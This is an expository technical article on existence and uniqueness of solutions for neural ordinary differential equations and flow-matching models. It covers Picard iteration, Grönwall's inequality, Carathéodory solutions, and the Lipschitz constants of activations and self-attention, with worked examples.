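# Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions in Learned Continuous-Time Models

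## Differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network

A learned continuous-time model is a machine-learning model that describes change with a differential equation learned from data. Most machine-learning models turn an input into an output through a fixed sequence of calculations. A continuous-time model instead has a state z, a list of numbers, and a rule that gives the rate at which each number is changing at every moment. To produce an output, a computer starts from some state and follows the rule for a set length of time. Kidger (2021) remarks in *On Neural Differential Equations*, a thesis that also surveys the field, that mathematicians typically ask first whether such a model has a solution and whether it has only one.

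In symbols, the rule and its starting point are

dz/dt = f(z, t), z(0) = z0.

The function f is the *vector field* (many papers write "velocity field"), z0 is the starting state, and together they make an *initial value problem*. If f gives the speed and direction of the water at each point on a river's surface at each moment, the solution is the path of a cork dropped in at z0. The time t appears in f because the current may change while the cork is travelling. The cork's position has two coordinates and a learned model's state may have thousands, but a solution is still the path of one particle.

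Scientists have traditionally written f as a formula. The SIR model in epidemiology, for example, divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed fractions s, i and r, and the infected fraction changes at the rate b·s·i − k·i. Only the constants b and k come from data. A *neural ordinary differential equation* (neural ODE) replaces the formula with a neural network, so nearly all of f is learned from data. The network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every number. Kidger describes this as ordinary modelling practice with a more flexible formula, and traces the idea to the 1990s, when researchers were already fitting networks of this kind to chemical reactions. The present field dates from *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova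 and colleagues, 2018).

### Residual networks and Euler steps

Chen and colleagues came to the subject from deep learning. A residual network is a standard design in which each layer adds a correction to whatever it receives, so that the new state is z + f(z). Now take the differential equation and suppose that the velocity stays constant for a short time h. The state after that time is approximately

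z(t + h) ≈ z(t) + h f(z(t), t).

This is one *Euler step*, the oldest numerical method for solving differential equations. With the factor h absorbed into f, it is exactly a residual layer. Chen and colleagues took the limit of more layers and smaller steps, which gives the differential equation. However, a residual network usually has separate weights in each layer, so the matching f has to vary with t, and ordinary training does nothing to make the weights of neighboring layers similar. A particular trained network may therefore be far from any smooth flow.

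In 2018, Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks with a single differential equation on a benchmark of handwritten digits and got a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network. Kidger thinks continuous time offers little benefit in image classification. Continuous time is more useful for data that arrive at irregular times. Chen and colleagues also tested models on extrapolating noisy two-dimensional spirals. When the models saw only 30 of the 100 points on each spiral, the error was 0.16 for the neural ODE and 0.39 for a recurrent network, which updates its state once per observation. With all 100 points, the errors were 0.13 and 0.18.

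A differential equation defined by a neural network almost never has a closed-form solution, so a program called a numerical solver has to approximate it. The solver evaluates f at a chosen point, moves the state a little, and repeats. The error of this approximation can be measured on an equation whose exact solution is known. The equation dz/dt = −z with z(0) = 1 has the solution e^(−t), which is 0.3679 at t = 1. Euler's method gives 0.3487 with ten steps and 0.3660 with a hundred. Heun's method takes a trial Euler step, evaluates f again at the end of it, and moves with the average of the two velocities. With twenty evaluations of f, Heun's method takes ten steps and gives 0.3685, while Euler's method takes twenty steps and gives 0.3585.

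More elaborate solvers estimate their error as they go and adjust the step to keep it within a tolerance set by the user. Chen and colleagues used a tolerance of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for sequences but could loosen it to 10⁻³ for classification without losing accuracy. The solver evaluated f more times as training went on, presumably because f was becoming more complicated. Training also calls for solving a second differential equation, the *adjoint equation*, backwards in time to find how each weight affects the result. To save memory, the solver in the 2018 method also recomputes the states backwards from the final one, which is valid only if a single trajectory leads to each final state.

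### Where learned vector fields are in use

Scientific modelling aims to recover the law behind some measurements. Hübers, Mauel and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations*, trained a network on simulated systems to estimate a vector field from noisy trajectories in a single pass, and tested it on data that included human motion. *ContextFlow* (2025) uses molecular measurements of tissue to learn the paths along which cells develop. Oh, Kam and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Differential Equations for Time Series Analysis*, give irregular sampling and missing values as the main reasons to model time series in continuous time. The most visible use is generating new data. Holderrieth and Erives's MIT lecture notes, *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2025), describe these two related methods as the backbone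 of the best image, audio and video generators. Chemists and biologists use them too. *MolFORM* (2025) designs candidate drug molecules with a learned vector field, and *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) designs proteins that attach to a chosen target.

In flow matching, the model draws a starting state x0 of pure random noise at t = 0, and a learned vector field carries it to something like a photograph at t = 1. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic training recipe: pick a noise sample x0 and a real example x1, pick a time t, go to the point (1 − t)x0 + t x1 on the straight line between them, and adjust the network so that its output there is closer to x1 − x0. The lines for many such pairs pass through the same region, and the network learns the average of their velocities. Only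 x0 is random, so once it is drawn, the equation is deterministic and a solver computes the solution. The image generator in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) takes 50 Euler steps per picture.

### The flow map

The *flow map* of a differential equation dz/dt = f(z) sends each starting state to the state its solution reaches after a time t. For dz/dt = −z, it is multiplication by e^(−t). If f also depends on time, the map needs both a starting time s and a finishing time t, and Φ(x, s, t) is the state at time t of the solution that was at x at time s. In a neural ODE, the network represents the vector field f, and the solver has to compute the flow map from it.

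Since fifty network evaluations per picture are expensive, some groups now train a network to output the flow map directly. *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026) writes it as

Φ(x, s, t) = x + (t − s) u(x, s, t),

where u is the average velocity over the journey. An Euler step has the same form, with the velocity at the start in place of the average. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) does the same for predicting the structures of biological molecules, and its definition of the flow map includes the words "unique solution". They are not decoration. If two solutions could leave the same state, there would be no single destination and so no function to learn. And if a solution ran off to infinity before time t, the function would have no value there.

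### Lipschitz continuity and well-posedness

The usual way to exclude both failures is to limit how steeply f varies from one state to the next. The vector field is *Lipschitz continuous* in z if there is a number L such that

|f(z1, t) − f(z2, t)| ≤ L |z1 − z2|

for every pair of states z1 and z2, at every time t. The smallest such L is the *Lipschitz constant*. In the river, it means that two corks a distance d apart never differ in velocity by more than L·d. For a function of one variable, it means that no straight line joining two points of the graph is steeper than L. Two examples:

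- tanh z, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, has constant 1, because its slope is 1 − tanh² z, which is largest at z = 0 and equals 1 there.
- √z has no constant at 0, because the line from 0 to a nearby point ε has slope 1/√ε, which is 10 at ε = 0.01 and 1,000 at ε = 0.000001.

The Lipschitz condition limits how steep a function can be, but doesn't require it to be smooth. ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, has a corner at 0 and still has Lipschitz constant 1. The function z² has slope 2z, so its constant is 2R on the interval from −R to R, and no single constant works for the whole line. Such a function is *locally* Lipschitz, while tanh and ReLU are *globally* Lipschitz. If f is continuous in t, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one solution for the whole time span when f is globally Lipschitz, but only near the start when f is locally Lipschitz.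 Hübers and colleagues trained on polynomial vector fields, which are only locally Lipschitz, and had to discard every simulated system whose state grew beyond 100 in size.

Jacques Hadamard's 1902 conditions for a *well-posed* problem are that a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the problem's data. For a neural ODE, the data include the weights as well as the starting state. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights and relies on each one changing the solution only slightly. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) proves continuity in the weights separately from existence and uniqueness.

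### The 2018 remark

Near the end of their paper, Chen and colleagues state that the existence and uniqueness theorem applies to their model if the network "has finite weights and uses Lipschitz nonlinearities, such as tanh or relu". They do not explain why, but the argument is short. Under these conditions each layer is Lipschitz, and the composition of two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, with a constant at most the product of their constants.

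Proving that these equations have unique solutions has become routine. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) proves that a Lipschitz activation gives a unique solution up to any finite time, and *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) does the same for ReLU networks that also respond to an outside control signal. Holderrieth and Erives tell their students that the assumptions are "almost always fulfilled in machine learning", reasoning that neural networks always have bounded derivatives. However, their version of the theorem requires the right-hand side to be continuously differentiable, which a ReLU network is not.

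Taken literally, the requirement of finite weights excludes only networks whose training has overflowed. It matters because the Lipschitz constant can grow with the weights. For example, tanh(wz) has Lipschitz constant |w|, and as w grows, the function approaches a jump from −1 to 1, which has no Lipschitz constant. The requirement also doesn't address weights that vary with t, which can be finite at every moment without staying below any common bound. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity* treats the weights as functions of time, and in its general setting the Picard–Lindelöf theorem does not apply. A separate argument still gives one solution, which satisfies the equation at almost every moment, and the ordinary theorem applies again if a single Lipschitz constant works for all t. Flow matching has the same difficulty. The velocity that leads to a single example x1 is (x1 − x)/(1 − t), whose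 Lipschitz constant is 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999.

The requirement on the nonlinearities is more restrictive. It excludes the square root, hard thresholds that switch from 0 to 1, and squaring, which is only locally Lipschitz. It also assumes that the network passes its signals through one layer after another. Multiplying two signals that both depend on the state violates this assumption. For example, z times z is z², which has no global Lipschitz constant even if every weight in the network is finite and every activation is tanh or ReLU. Networks that multiply signals this way are common enough that "always" in the lecture notes is too strong.

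Even when all the premises hold, the Lipschitz constant may be finite but enormous. The equation dz/dt = 20z meets every condition, yet over one unit of time it multiplies a small error in the starting state by about 485 million. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) connects large constants with stiffness, meaning motion so fast that ordinary solvers need very small steps to remain stable. Some practitioners therefore limit the weights by clipping them or rescaling each matrix, and Oh and colleagues report that this helps training as well as theory. The theorem also covers only the equation's exact solution, and the solver output that a user sees may differ noticeably from it.

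Uniqueness does not show that f is the right vector field, because the theorem takes f as given. Hübers and colleagues point out that observed trajectories constrain a vector field only along their own paths and leave it largely undetermined elsewhere. Two networks can fit the same measurements equally well, each with exactly one solution from every starting state, and still predict quite different trajectories from a new starting state.

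## The Picard–Lindelöf theorem and why it holds

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem takes its name from Émile Picard and Ernst Lindelöf, who developed its proof in the late nineteenth century. Its global form concerns the problem dz/dt = f(z, t), z(0) = z0, over a time span from 0 to T, and it has two premises:

- f is continuous in t.
- f is Lipschitz continuous in z, with a single constant L for every t from 0 to T.

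The conclusion is that for each starting state z0, exactly one path z(t) over the whole span starts at z0 and obeys the equation.

Continuity in t ensures that a solution has the prescribed velocity at every moment. Both existence up to time T and uniqueness depend on the Lipschitz condition. As O'Reilly's *A.2 Linear Systems*, a textbook appendix, points out, the proof needs a constant L only for each closed and bounded time interval, and L can differ between intervals. The flow-matching velocity (x1 − x)/(1 − t) therefore has exactly one solution up to any time before t = 1, but the theorem doesn't cover t = 1 itself.

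The equation

dz/dt = 2 tanh z, z(0) = 0.5

is a neural ODE with a single neuron, and it is simple enough to check every step of the proof by hand. Here f doesn't depend on t, so the first premise holds automatically. Since tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, L = 2. The equation also has an exact solution. With sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, tanh z is sinh z / cosh z, and the chain rule gives sinh z the rate of change cosh z · 2 tanh z = 2 sinh z. So sinh z doubles as fast as any quantity that grows at twice its own size:

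sinh z(t) = sinh(0.5) e^(2t),

which makes z(1) about 2.058.

### Successive approximation

The proof begins by replacing the differential equation with an integral equation. A path's position at time t is its starting point plus all the velocity it has accumulated since, so a solution must satisfy

z(t) = z0 + ∫₀ᵗ f(z(s), s) ds.

Conversely, any continuous path that satisfies this equation solves the original problem. The University of Washington's *Ordinary Differential Equations* lecture notes explain that this form is preferable because it includes the starting state and lets one work with paths assumed only to be continuous. Any continuous path that satisfies the equation must also have a derivative.

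The integral equation has the unknown path on both sides, and this suggests a way to solve it. Guess a path, put the guess into the right-hand side, and take the result as the next guess. The simplest guess is to stay at the starting state, y0(t) = 0.5. In the example, the velocity at 0.5 is 2 tanh(0.5) = 0.924, so the next guess is

y1(t) = 0.5 + 0.924t.

This is one long Euler step. The next guess, y2, adds up the velocities that the state would have if it moved along y1, and so on. Mathematicians call the procedure *Picard iteration*. For the tanh equation it gives these values:

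| Path | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| y1 | 0.962 | 1.424 |
| y2 | 1.117 | 1.944 |
| y3 | 1.144 | 2.043 |
| y4 | 1.147 | 2.056 |
| Exact solution | 1.148 | 2.058 |

The guesses converge because, on a short enough stretch of time, each round of the procedure brings any two paths closer together. The distance between two paths here is the largest gap between them at any time. If two paths over a stretch of length δ are at most d apart, then by the Lipschitz condition the velocities along them differ by at most L·d. Integrating these velocities for a time of at most δ gives two new paths at most Lδ·d apart. If δ is shorter than 1/L, the factor Lδ is less than 1, and the procedure is called a *contraction*. In the example, 1/L is 0.5, so on a stretch of length 0.4 each round shrinks the distance to at most 0.8 of what it was.

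Existence and uniqueness on the short stretch both follow. The distance between successive guesses shrinks at least as fast as the powers of Lδ, so the guesses converge to a limit. The limit is continuous because the guesses converge uniformly over the stretch, and another round of the procedure leaves it unchanged, so it satisfies the integral equation. If two solutions were a distance d apart, a round of the procedure would leave both unchanged but also bring them within Lδ·d of each other, which is possible only if d = 0. This is an application of Banach's 1922 fixed-point theorem, which states that a contraction on a suitable space leaves exactly one point unchanged.

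### From short stretches to any time T

The contraction argument covers only intervals shorter than 1/L. We can extend the solution by solving the equation on successive short intervals, each starting from the state where the previous one ended. In the example, intervals of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 take the state from 0.5 to 0.990, then 1.677, then 2.058. The joined path also satisfies the equation where the intervals meet, because the velocity on both sides is f at the same state and time.

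Solutions on short time intervals can be joined to reach any time T because L is the same everywhere, so each interval can be as long as the last and finitely many are enough. If L grew as the state moved outwards, the permitted intervals would get shorter, and even infinitely many of them might add up to a finite time. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* uses this argument for a neural ODE with a wide layer of random weights. Each interval there must be shorter than 1/(σ·L1), where σ sets the scale of the weights and L1 is the Lipschitz constant of the activation.

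The table above shows the iteration converging at t = 1, which is twice as far as the contraction argument allows. A sharper estimate explains this. Let M be the largest speed at the starting state, 0.924 in the example. The first guess can't move further than M·t from the start. The velocities along y0 and y1 at time s therefore differ by at most L·M·s, and integrating gives a gap between y1 and y2 of at most M·L·t²/2. Each further round brings another factor of L and another integration, so the gap between one guess and the next is at most

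M L^(k−1) t^k / k!

at round k. The factorial k! eventually outgrows any power, so the gaps have a finite sum whatever L and t are, and the guesses converge on the whole span from 0 to T without any joining. For the tanh equation at t = 1, this estimate puts y4 within 0.18 of the solution, when in fact it is within 0.002. It puts y10 within 0.00003. Kimura, Matsui and Mizuno (2024), in *Universal approximation property of ODENet and ResNet with a single activation function*, use the same estimate to prove that the neural ODEs they study have solutions.

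Radboud University's lecture notes prove the result for any T in another way, by changing how distance is measured. They multiply the gap between two paths at time t by e^(−2Lt), so that later gaps count for less. Each round of the iteration then at least halves the distance, however long the time span, so a single use of Banach's theorem proves the global result.

The proof is constructive, so it gives a procedure for computing the solution. The Radboud notes advise against using it that way because other methods are easier to program and need less memory. Each round of Picard iteration works with an entire path, while an Euler or Heun step needs only the current state.

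### Grönwall's inequality

The contraction argument does not show directly what happens when two solutions start from slightly different states. For that the standard tool is *Grönwall's inequality*. In its simplest form, if a quantity u(t) never grows faster than a constant a times its own size, so that du/dt ≤ a·u, then

u(t) ≤ u(0) e^(at).

*Well-posedness for ODEs* (Hanche-Olsen, 2007) proves it in one line. The derivative of e^(−at) u(t) is e^(−at)(du/dt − a·u), which is never positive because du/dt ≤ a·u, so e^(−at) u(t) can't increase.

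Let x(t) and y(t) be two solutions of the same equation, and let u be the distance between them. The distance changes no faster than the difference of the velocities, which is at most L·u. Grönwall's inequality then gives

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(Lt) |x(0) − y(0)|.

If the two solutions start at the same state, the right-hand side is zero and they never separate, which gives a second proof of uniqueness. If they start a small distance apart, they are at most e^(LT) times as far apart at time T, so the solution depends continuously on the starting state, as Hadamard's third condition requires. The distance may have no derivative at a moment when the two paths meet, so the Washington notes apply the inequality to the squared distance, which always has a derivative and grows at a rate of at most 2L times its value.

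For the tanh equation, e^(LT) is e², or 7.39, at t = 1. Solutions starting at 0.5 and 0.6 reach 2.058 and 2.253, so a gap of 0.1 grows to 0.195, while the bound allows 0.739. The solution starting at 0 stays there and the one starting at 0.01 reaches 0.0738, so their gap grows by a factor of 7.38. Near zero the slope of 2 tanh z is almost exactly 2, so the bound is nearly exact. Further out the curve flattens, and the bound overestimates the gap because it uses the steepest slope everywhere.

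The argument also works backwards in time. Reversing time replaces f with −f, which has the same Lipschitz constant, so only one trajectory can lead to a given final state. The memory-saving training method of 2018 requires this uniqueness.

Training changes f as well as the state, and Grönwall's inequality also bounds the effect of changing f. Suppose two vector fields never differ by more than ε and both have Lipschitz constant L. An estimate in the Radboud notes implies that their solutions from the same starting state are at most ε(e^(LT) − 1)/L apart at time T. For example, changing 2 tanh z to 2.1 tanh z alters the velocity by less than 0.1 everywhere. The bound on the change in z(1) is 0.319, and z(1) actually changes from 2.058 to 2.155. Hanche-Olsen deduces the same kind of continuity without a new estimate by adding the weights to the state variables, each with the equation dw/dt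 = 0. Changing a weight is then the same as changing a starting state. This requires f to be at least locally Lipschitz in the weights too.

Gradient-based training needs slightly more than continuity, because it uses the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state and the weights. Hanche-Olsen explains that if f has a Lipschitz derivative in z, the solution is differentiable with respect to its starting state, and this derivative satisfies a linear differential equation along the trajectory. In the example, the derivative of z(1) with respect to z(0) is 2.09, well below the limit of 7.39.

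### Local existence and the linear-growth rule

For vector fields that are only locally Lipschitz, the theorem has a local form. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f in a ball of radius r around z0, and let M be the greatest speed there. A solution starting at z0 takes at least r/M to leave the ball, and the local theorem guarantees exactly one solution for at least that long, provided f meets the conditions throughout that time. The Radboud notes deduce this from the global theorem by replacing f outside the ball with its value at the nearest point of the ball's surface. The altered field has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 2L, so it has exactly one solution over the whole time span. The two fields agree inside the ball, so their solutions are the same until they leave it.

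The theorem can guarantee a solution for a much shorter time than the solution exists. For dz/dt = z² with z(0) = 1, the greatest speed in a ball of radius r is (1 + r)², so the guaranteed time is r/(1 + r)². This is largest at r = 1, where it is 0.25. The true solution is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. For dz/dt = 2 tanh z, the speed never exceeds 2, so the guaranteed time is at least r/2, which exceeds any T if r is large enough.

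A local Lipschitz condition guarantees a solution only for a limited time, but the solution is unique for as long as it exists. The Washington notes prove uniqueness by supposing that two solutions from the same start eventually part. Since f is Lipschitz near the state where they part, Grönwall's inequality implies that they agree for a little longer, a contradiction.

Applying the local theorem repeatedly extends a solution to a longest possible time span. If that span ends at a finite time, and f is defined for all states and times, the Washington notes show that the solution must leave every bounded region as the end approaches. It cannot stop at some state, because the local theorem would extend it from there. To prove that a solution lasts for all time, it is therefore enough to show that it stays bounded over every finite time span.

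This leads to a rule that covers many fields without a global Lipschitz constant. If f is continuous in t, locally Lipschitz in z, and grows at most linearly with the size of the state,

|f(z, t)| ≤ a + b|z|,

then every starting state has exactly one solution for all time. To prove it, put the growth condition into the integral equation. This gives |z(t)| ≤ |z0| + aT plus the integral of b|z(s)| up to time t, and the integral form of Grönwall's inequality turns that into

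|z(t)| ≤ (|z0| + aT) e^(bT).

The solution stays inside a ball up to any finite time T, so it can't end at T. The global theorem is a special case of the rule, because a field with a single Lipschitz constant L has speed at most |f(0, t)| + L|z|. The rule also covers dz/dt = z sin z, whose slope is unbounded but whose speed never exceeds |z|.

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) applies a version of this rule to a continuous-time model of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each word or word fragment as a vector, and its attention layers multiply these vectors by a matrix and take weighted averages of the results. The weights depend on the vectors, and the paper's bound on how steeply the average varies grows with the square of the vectors' size. But an average can't be larger than the largest vector averaged, so attention's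 output grows only linearly with the vectors' size, which is enough for the rule to apply.

### Carathéodory's version for weights that jump in time

A residual network has separate weights in each layer, so its closest continuous-time model keeps the weights constant over one stretch of time and then switches them abruptly to new values. Such a field is not continuous in t, so the ordinary theorem does not apply to the whole span. If the number of switches is finite, we can still construct the solution by solving the equation up to each switch, restarting from there with the new weights, and joining the pieces.

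For example, let the weight w in dz/dt = w tanh z be 2 until t = 0.5 and 1 afterwards, again with z(0) = 0.5. The state reaches 1.148 at the switch and 1.584 at t = 1. At the switch its speed drops from 1.63 to 0.82, so the path has no derivative there. The path is continuous and obeys the equation at every other time, but it isn't a solution in the ordinary sense.

Constantin Carathéodory's theory formally defines this kind of solution as a path that satisfies the integral equation, which means that it obeys the differential equation except on a set of times whose total length is zero. His theorem requires f to be continuous in z at each fixed time but only *measurable* in t, a mild condition that lets f jump arbitrarily often. On each bounded region of states, the speed must also stay below some function of time with a finite integral. These conditions guarantee at least one solution for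 some length of time. Adding a Lipschitz constant L(t), which may vary with time but must have a finite integral, makes the solution unique and ensures that it lasts for the whole span.

For fields of this kind, Kimura and colleagues require one Lipschitz constant for all times but no continuity in t, and successive approximation still gives exactly one solution. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* allows even unbounded weights, provided the integral of their square is finite. Its proof discounts distances between paths as the Radboud notes do, but the discount at time t depends on A(t), the integral of the Lipschitz constant up to t. Each iteration multiplies the discounted distance by at most 1 − e^(−A(T)), which is less than 1. For the weights that switch from 2 to 1, A(1) is 1.5 and the factor is 0.78.

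When the Lipschitz constant varies in time, e^(A(T)) also replaces e^(LT) in Grönwall's inequality, so the bound depends on the constant's integral over time rather than its peak. A weight equal to t^(−1/4) is infinite at t = 0, but its integral from 0 to 1 is 4/3, so the distance between two solutions of dz/dt = t^(−1/4) tanh z can grow by a factor of at most 3.8 over that interval. The flow-matching constant 1/(1 − t) has an infinite integral up to t = 1, so Carathéodory's version doesn't cover t = 1 either. For ordinary neural ODEs, *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity* adds a training penalty on weights that change quickly with t. This makes the trained weights continuous in t, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem applies again.

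Jumps in time can also arise when the weights are constant. The adjoint equation, solved backwards during training, contains the slope of the activation at the current state. For ReLU this slope is either 0 or 1, and it switches whenever an input to the activation crosses zero. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* uses the fact that the adjoint equation is linear once the forward trajectory is known, and proves uniqueness for any Lipschitz activation by checking the Lipschitz condition and applying Picard–Lindelöf. This is sufficient for tanh, whose slope varies continuously, but with ReLU the coefficients may jump, so the proof needs Carathéodory's version of the theorem, which applies because the slope never exceeds 1.

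### Sufficient but not necessary conditions

These conditions are all sufficient, but none is necessary. An equation can break the Lipschitz condition and still have exactly one solution. For example, consider dz/dt = 1 + √|z| with z(0) = 0. Like √z, the right-hand side has no Lipschitz constant at 0. But the velocity is always at least 1, so the state passes each point only once, at a time the equation determines, and no second solution can start from 0. Without the 1, the equation has many solutions from the same start, even though the right-hand side is just as steep. By Peano's theorem, continuity of f is enough for a solution to exist, at least for a short time, but uniqueness then depends on details that the Lipschitz condition doesn't capture.

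The linear-growth rule can also fail without harm. The field −z³ grows faster than linearly, but it always points towards zero, so every solution stays within its starting distance of zero and exists for all future time. With the opposite sign, dz/dt = z³, the solution from z(0) = 2 reaches infinity at t = 1/8. The two fields grow equally fast and have equally steep slopes, so a test based only on size or steepness can't distinguish them. If training determines the sign of such a term, a proof that solutions exist for all future time has to use the sign as well.

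## Which networks meet the conditions

### The product bound

The global theorem needs a single Lipschitz constant. For a plain chain of layers, we can get one by multiplying the layers' constants. Suppose one layer has constant L1 and the next has constant L2. Two inputs a distance d apart leave the first layer at most L1·d apart and the second at most L2·L1·d apart, so the two layers together have a constant of at most L1·L2. The same step works for every further layer.

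A weight matrix W stretches some vectors more than others. Its constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, known as its *spectral norm* ‖W‖. Adding a constant vector changes no distances. An activation acts on each number separately, so its constant is the steepest slope of its graph. For a network with weight matrices W1 to Wk and k − 1 activations of steepest slope s, this gives the *product bound*:

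L ≤ s^(k−1) ‖W1‖ ‖W2‖ ⋯ ‖Wk‖.

For example, if f(z) = W2 tanh(W1 z), with ‖W1‖ = 3 and ‖W2‖ = 4, then L ≤ 12.

The product bound is usually loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Suppose W1 multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, while W2 leaves the first alone and multiplies the second by 4. Then f(z) = (tanh 3z1, 4 tanh z2) has constant 4, but the product bound is 12. Over one unit of time, Grönwall's inequality limits the growth of a gap between two solutions to a factor of about 55 with L = 4 and about 163,000 with L = 12. The bound also assumes that all the activations reach their steepest slope together. The function ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so its constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 because it counts both ReLUs although only one is active at a time.

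Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ordinary networks. This doesn't matter for existence and uniqueness, since any finite constant is enough.

The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' constants, so a residual block z + φ(z) has constant at most 1 plus that of φ. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends this to any network that passes signals forward and adds them. Multiplying the constants along each route from input to output and adding the products gives an upper bound on the network's constant L. Two residual blocks in sequence whose φ have constants 3 and 4 give four routes, so L ≤ 1 + 3 + 4 + 12 = 20.

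The product of two Lipschitz signals g and h is also Lipschitz if both are bounded. If their sizes never exceed G and H, the product's Lipschitz constant is at most G times the constant of h plus H times the constant of g. If either signal is unbounded, the product may have no global Lipschitz constant.

### Activation functions

| Activation | Steepest slope | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | globally |
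| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/4 | globally |
| ReLU | 1 | globally |
| Leaky ReLU, slope a for negative z | the larger of 1 and a | globally |
| Softplus, log(1 + e^z) | 1 | globally |
| GELU | about 1.13 | globally |
| SiLU, also called Swish | about 1.1 | globally |
| Squared ReLU | no limit | locally |
| z², z³ and higher powers | no limit | locally |
| √\|z\| and other powers between 0 and 1 | infinite at 0 | not at 0 |

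Luo and colleagues derive the constants for the smooth activations in the table and correct earlier papers that gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. GELU and SiLU multiply z by an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They meet the condition even though z is unbounded, because the curve flattens much faster than z grows. Their maximum slopes are slightly above 1 because, for positive z, the graph first drops below the line y = z and then rises faster than the line to close the gap.

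Squared ReLU is 0 for negative z and z² for positive z. Consider

dz/dt = ReLU(z)², z(0) = 1.

The state stays positive, so this is the earlier equation dz/dt = z². Its solution follows from the quantity 1/z, which changes at the rate −(dz/dt)/z² = −1, so that 1/z = 1 − t and

z(t) = 1/(1 − t).

For dz/dt = z² with z(0) = 1, the state is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and there is no solution at t = 1. This escape to infinity in finite time is called *blow-up*. A solution starting at z0 > 0 blows up at t = 1/z0, so the flow map up to time 1 exists only for starting states below 1. Training can also cause blow-up. If the equation is dz/dt = wz² with a learned weight w, the state at t = 1 from z(0) = 1 is 1/(1 − w), which is 10 for w = 0.9 and 100 for w = 0.99, and does not exist for w = 1.

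Ehrhardt, Gottschalk and Riedlinger (2025), in *Numerical and Statistical Analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta Time Integration*, nevertheless choose squared ReLU. Their training objective contains derivatives of the vector field, and deep networks that use squared ReLU can approximate a function and its first derivatives together. They work in a bounded region and assume that the field has no component across its boundary, so solutions stay inside, where squared ReLU is Lipschitz. This assumption has to hold exactly, because if a network only approximates such a field, its own field could point slightly outwards somewhere on the boundary, and a solution could leave there.

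Current language models commonly multiply two signals in a layer called SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated unit, with Llama-3 and Qwen3 among the examples. It computes

W_down (W_up x ⊙ SiLU(W_gate x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With one neuron and all weights equal to 1, this is z·SiLU(z), which is close to z² for large z. The solution of dz/dt = z·SiLU(z) from z = 1 blows up at t ≈ 1.15. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes out the matrix of slopes for SwiGLU, and its terms contain W_up x and SiLU(W_gate x), both of which can grow with the input. In measurements on a language model, the norm of this matrix exceeded 1 in every layer.

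Scientists bring in polynomials when they combine a known law with a network. Kidger gives the Lotka–Volterra model of prey x and predators y as an example, with small networks f and g added to correct the theory:

dx/dt = αx − βxy + f(x, y), dy/dt = −γy + δxy + g(x, y).

Without f and g, positive populations stay positive, so the prey grow no faster than αx and the solution exists for all time. If y were negative and x positive, the xy terms would make the prey grow and the predators fall ever faster, and the solution would blow up. The original equations never reach this case from a positive start, because every term in the predators' equation is zero at y = 0. A learned correction g need not be zero there, so it can push y below zero.

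Powers between 0 and 1 grow too slowly to cause blow-up, but even the local theorem doesn't apply to them at zero, so the same starting point could have more than one solution.

### Self-attention

The vectors that attention averages are its *tokens*. For a sequence of n tokens, the output for token i is

output_i = V (P_i1 x_1 + … + P_in x_n).

V is a learned matrix. To find the weights for token i, the layer computes a score x_i · A x_j for every token j, where A is the product of two more learned matrices and a scaling factor. It then applies the *softmax*, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1.

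Kim and colleagues proved that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and A and V are both 1. Put the first token at 0. All its scores are 0, so its weights are equal and its output is the plain mean of the tokens. Now move it slightly to the right. Its scores become proportional to the other tokens, so the weights shift towards the positive tokens and away from the negative ones. The further apart the tokens are, the faster the average moves. At 0, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is exactly

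1/n + (the variance of the tokens).

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. With tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope is 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667.

The full proof covers tokens of any dimension and several attention operations running in parallel, and adding constant vectors inside the scores doesn't change the result. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect may destabilise training when some inputs are near zero and others are large. They propose *L2 attention*, which computes scores from the squared distance between tokens. It has a global constant if the two matrices that make up A are tied, and the researchers' bound on that constant grows roughly as √n log n.

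Ordinary attention does have a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if no token is longer than R, the constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^(1/2).

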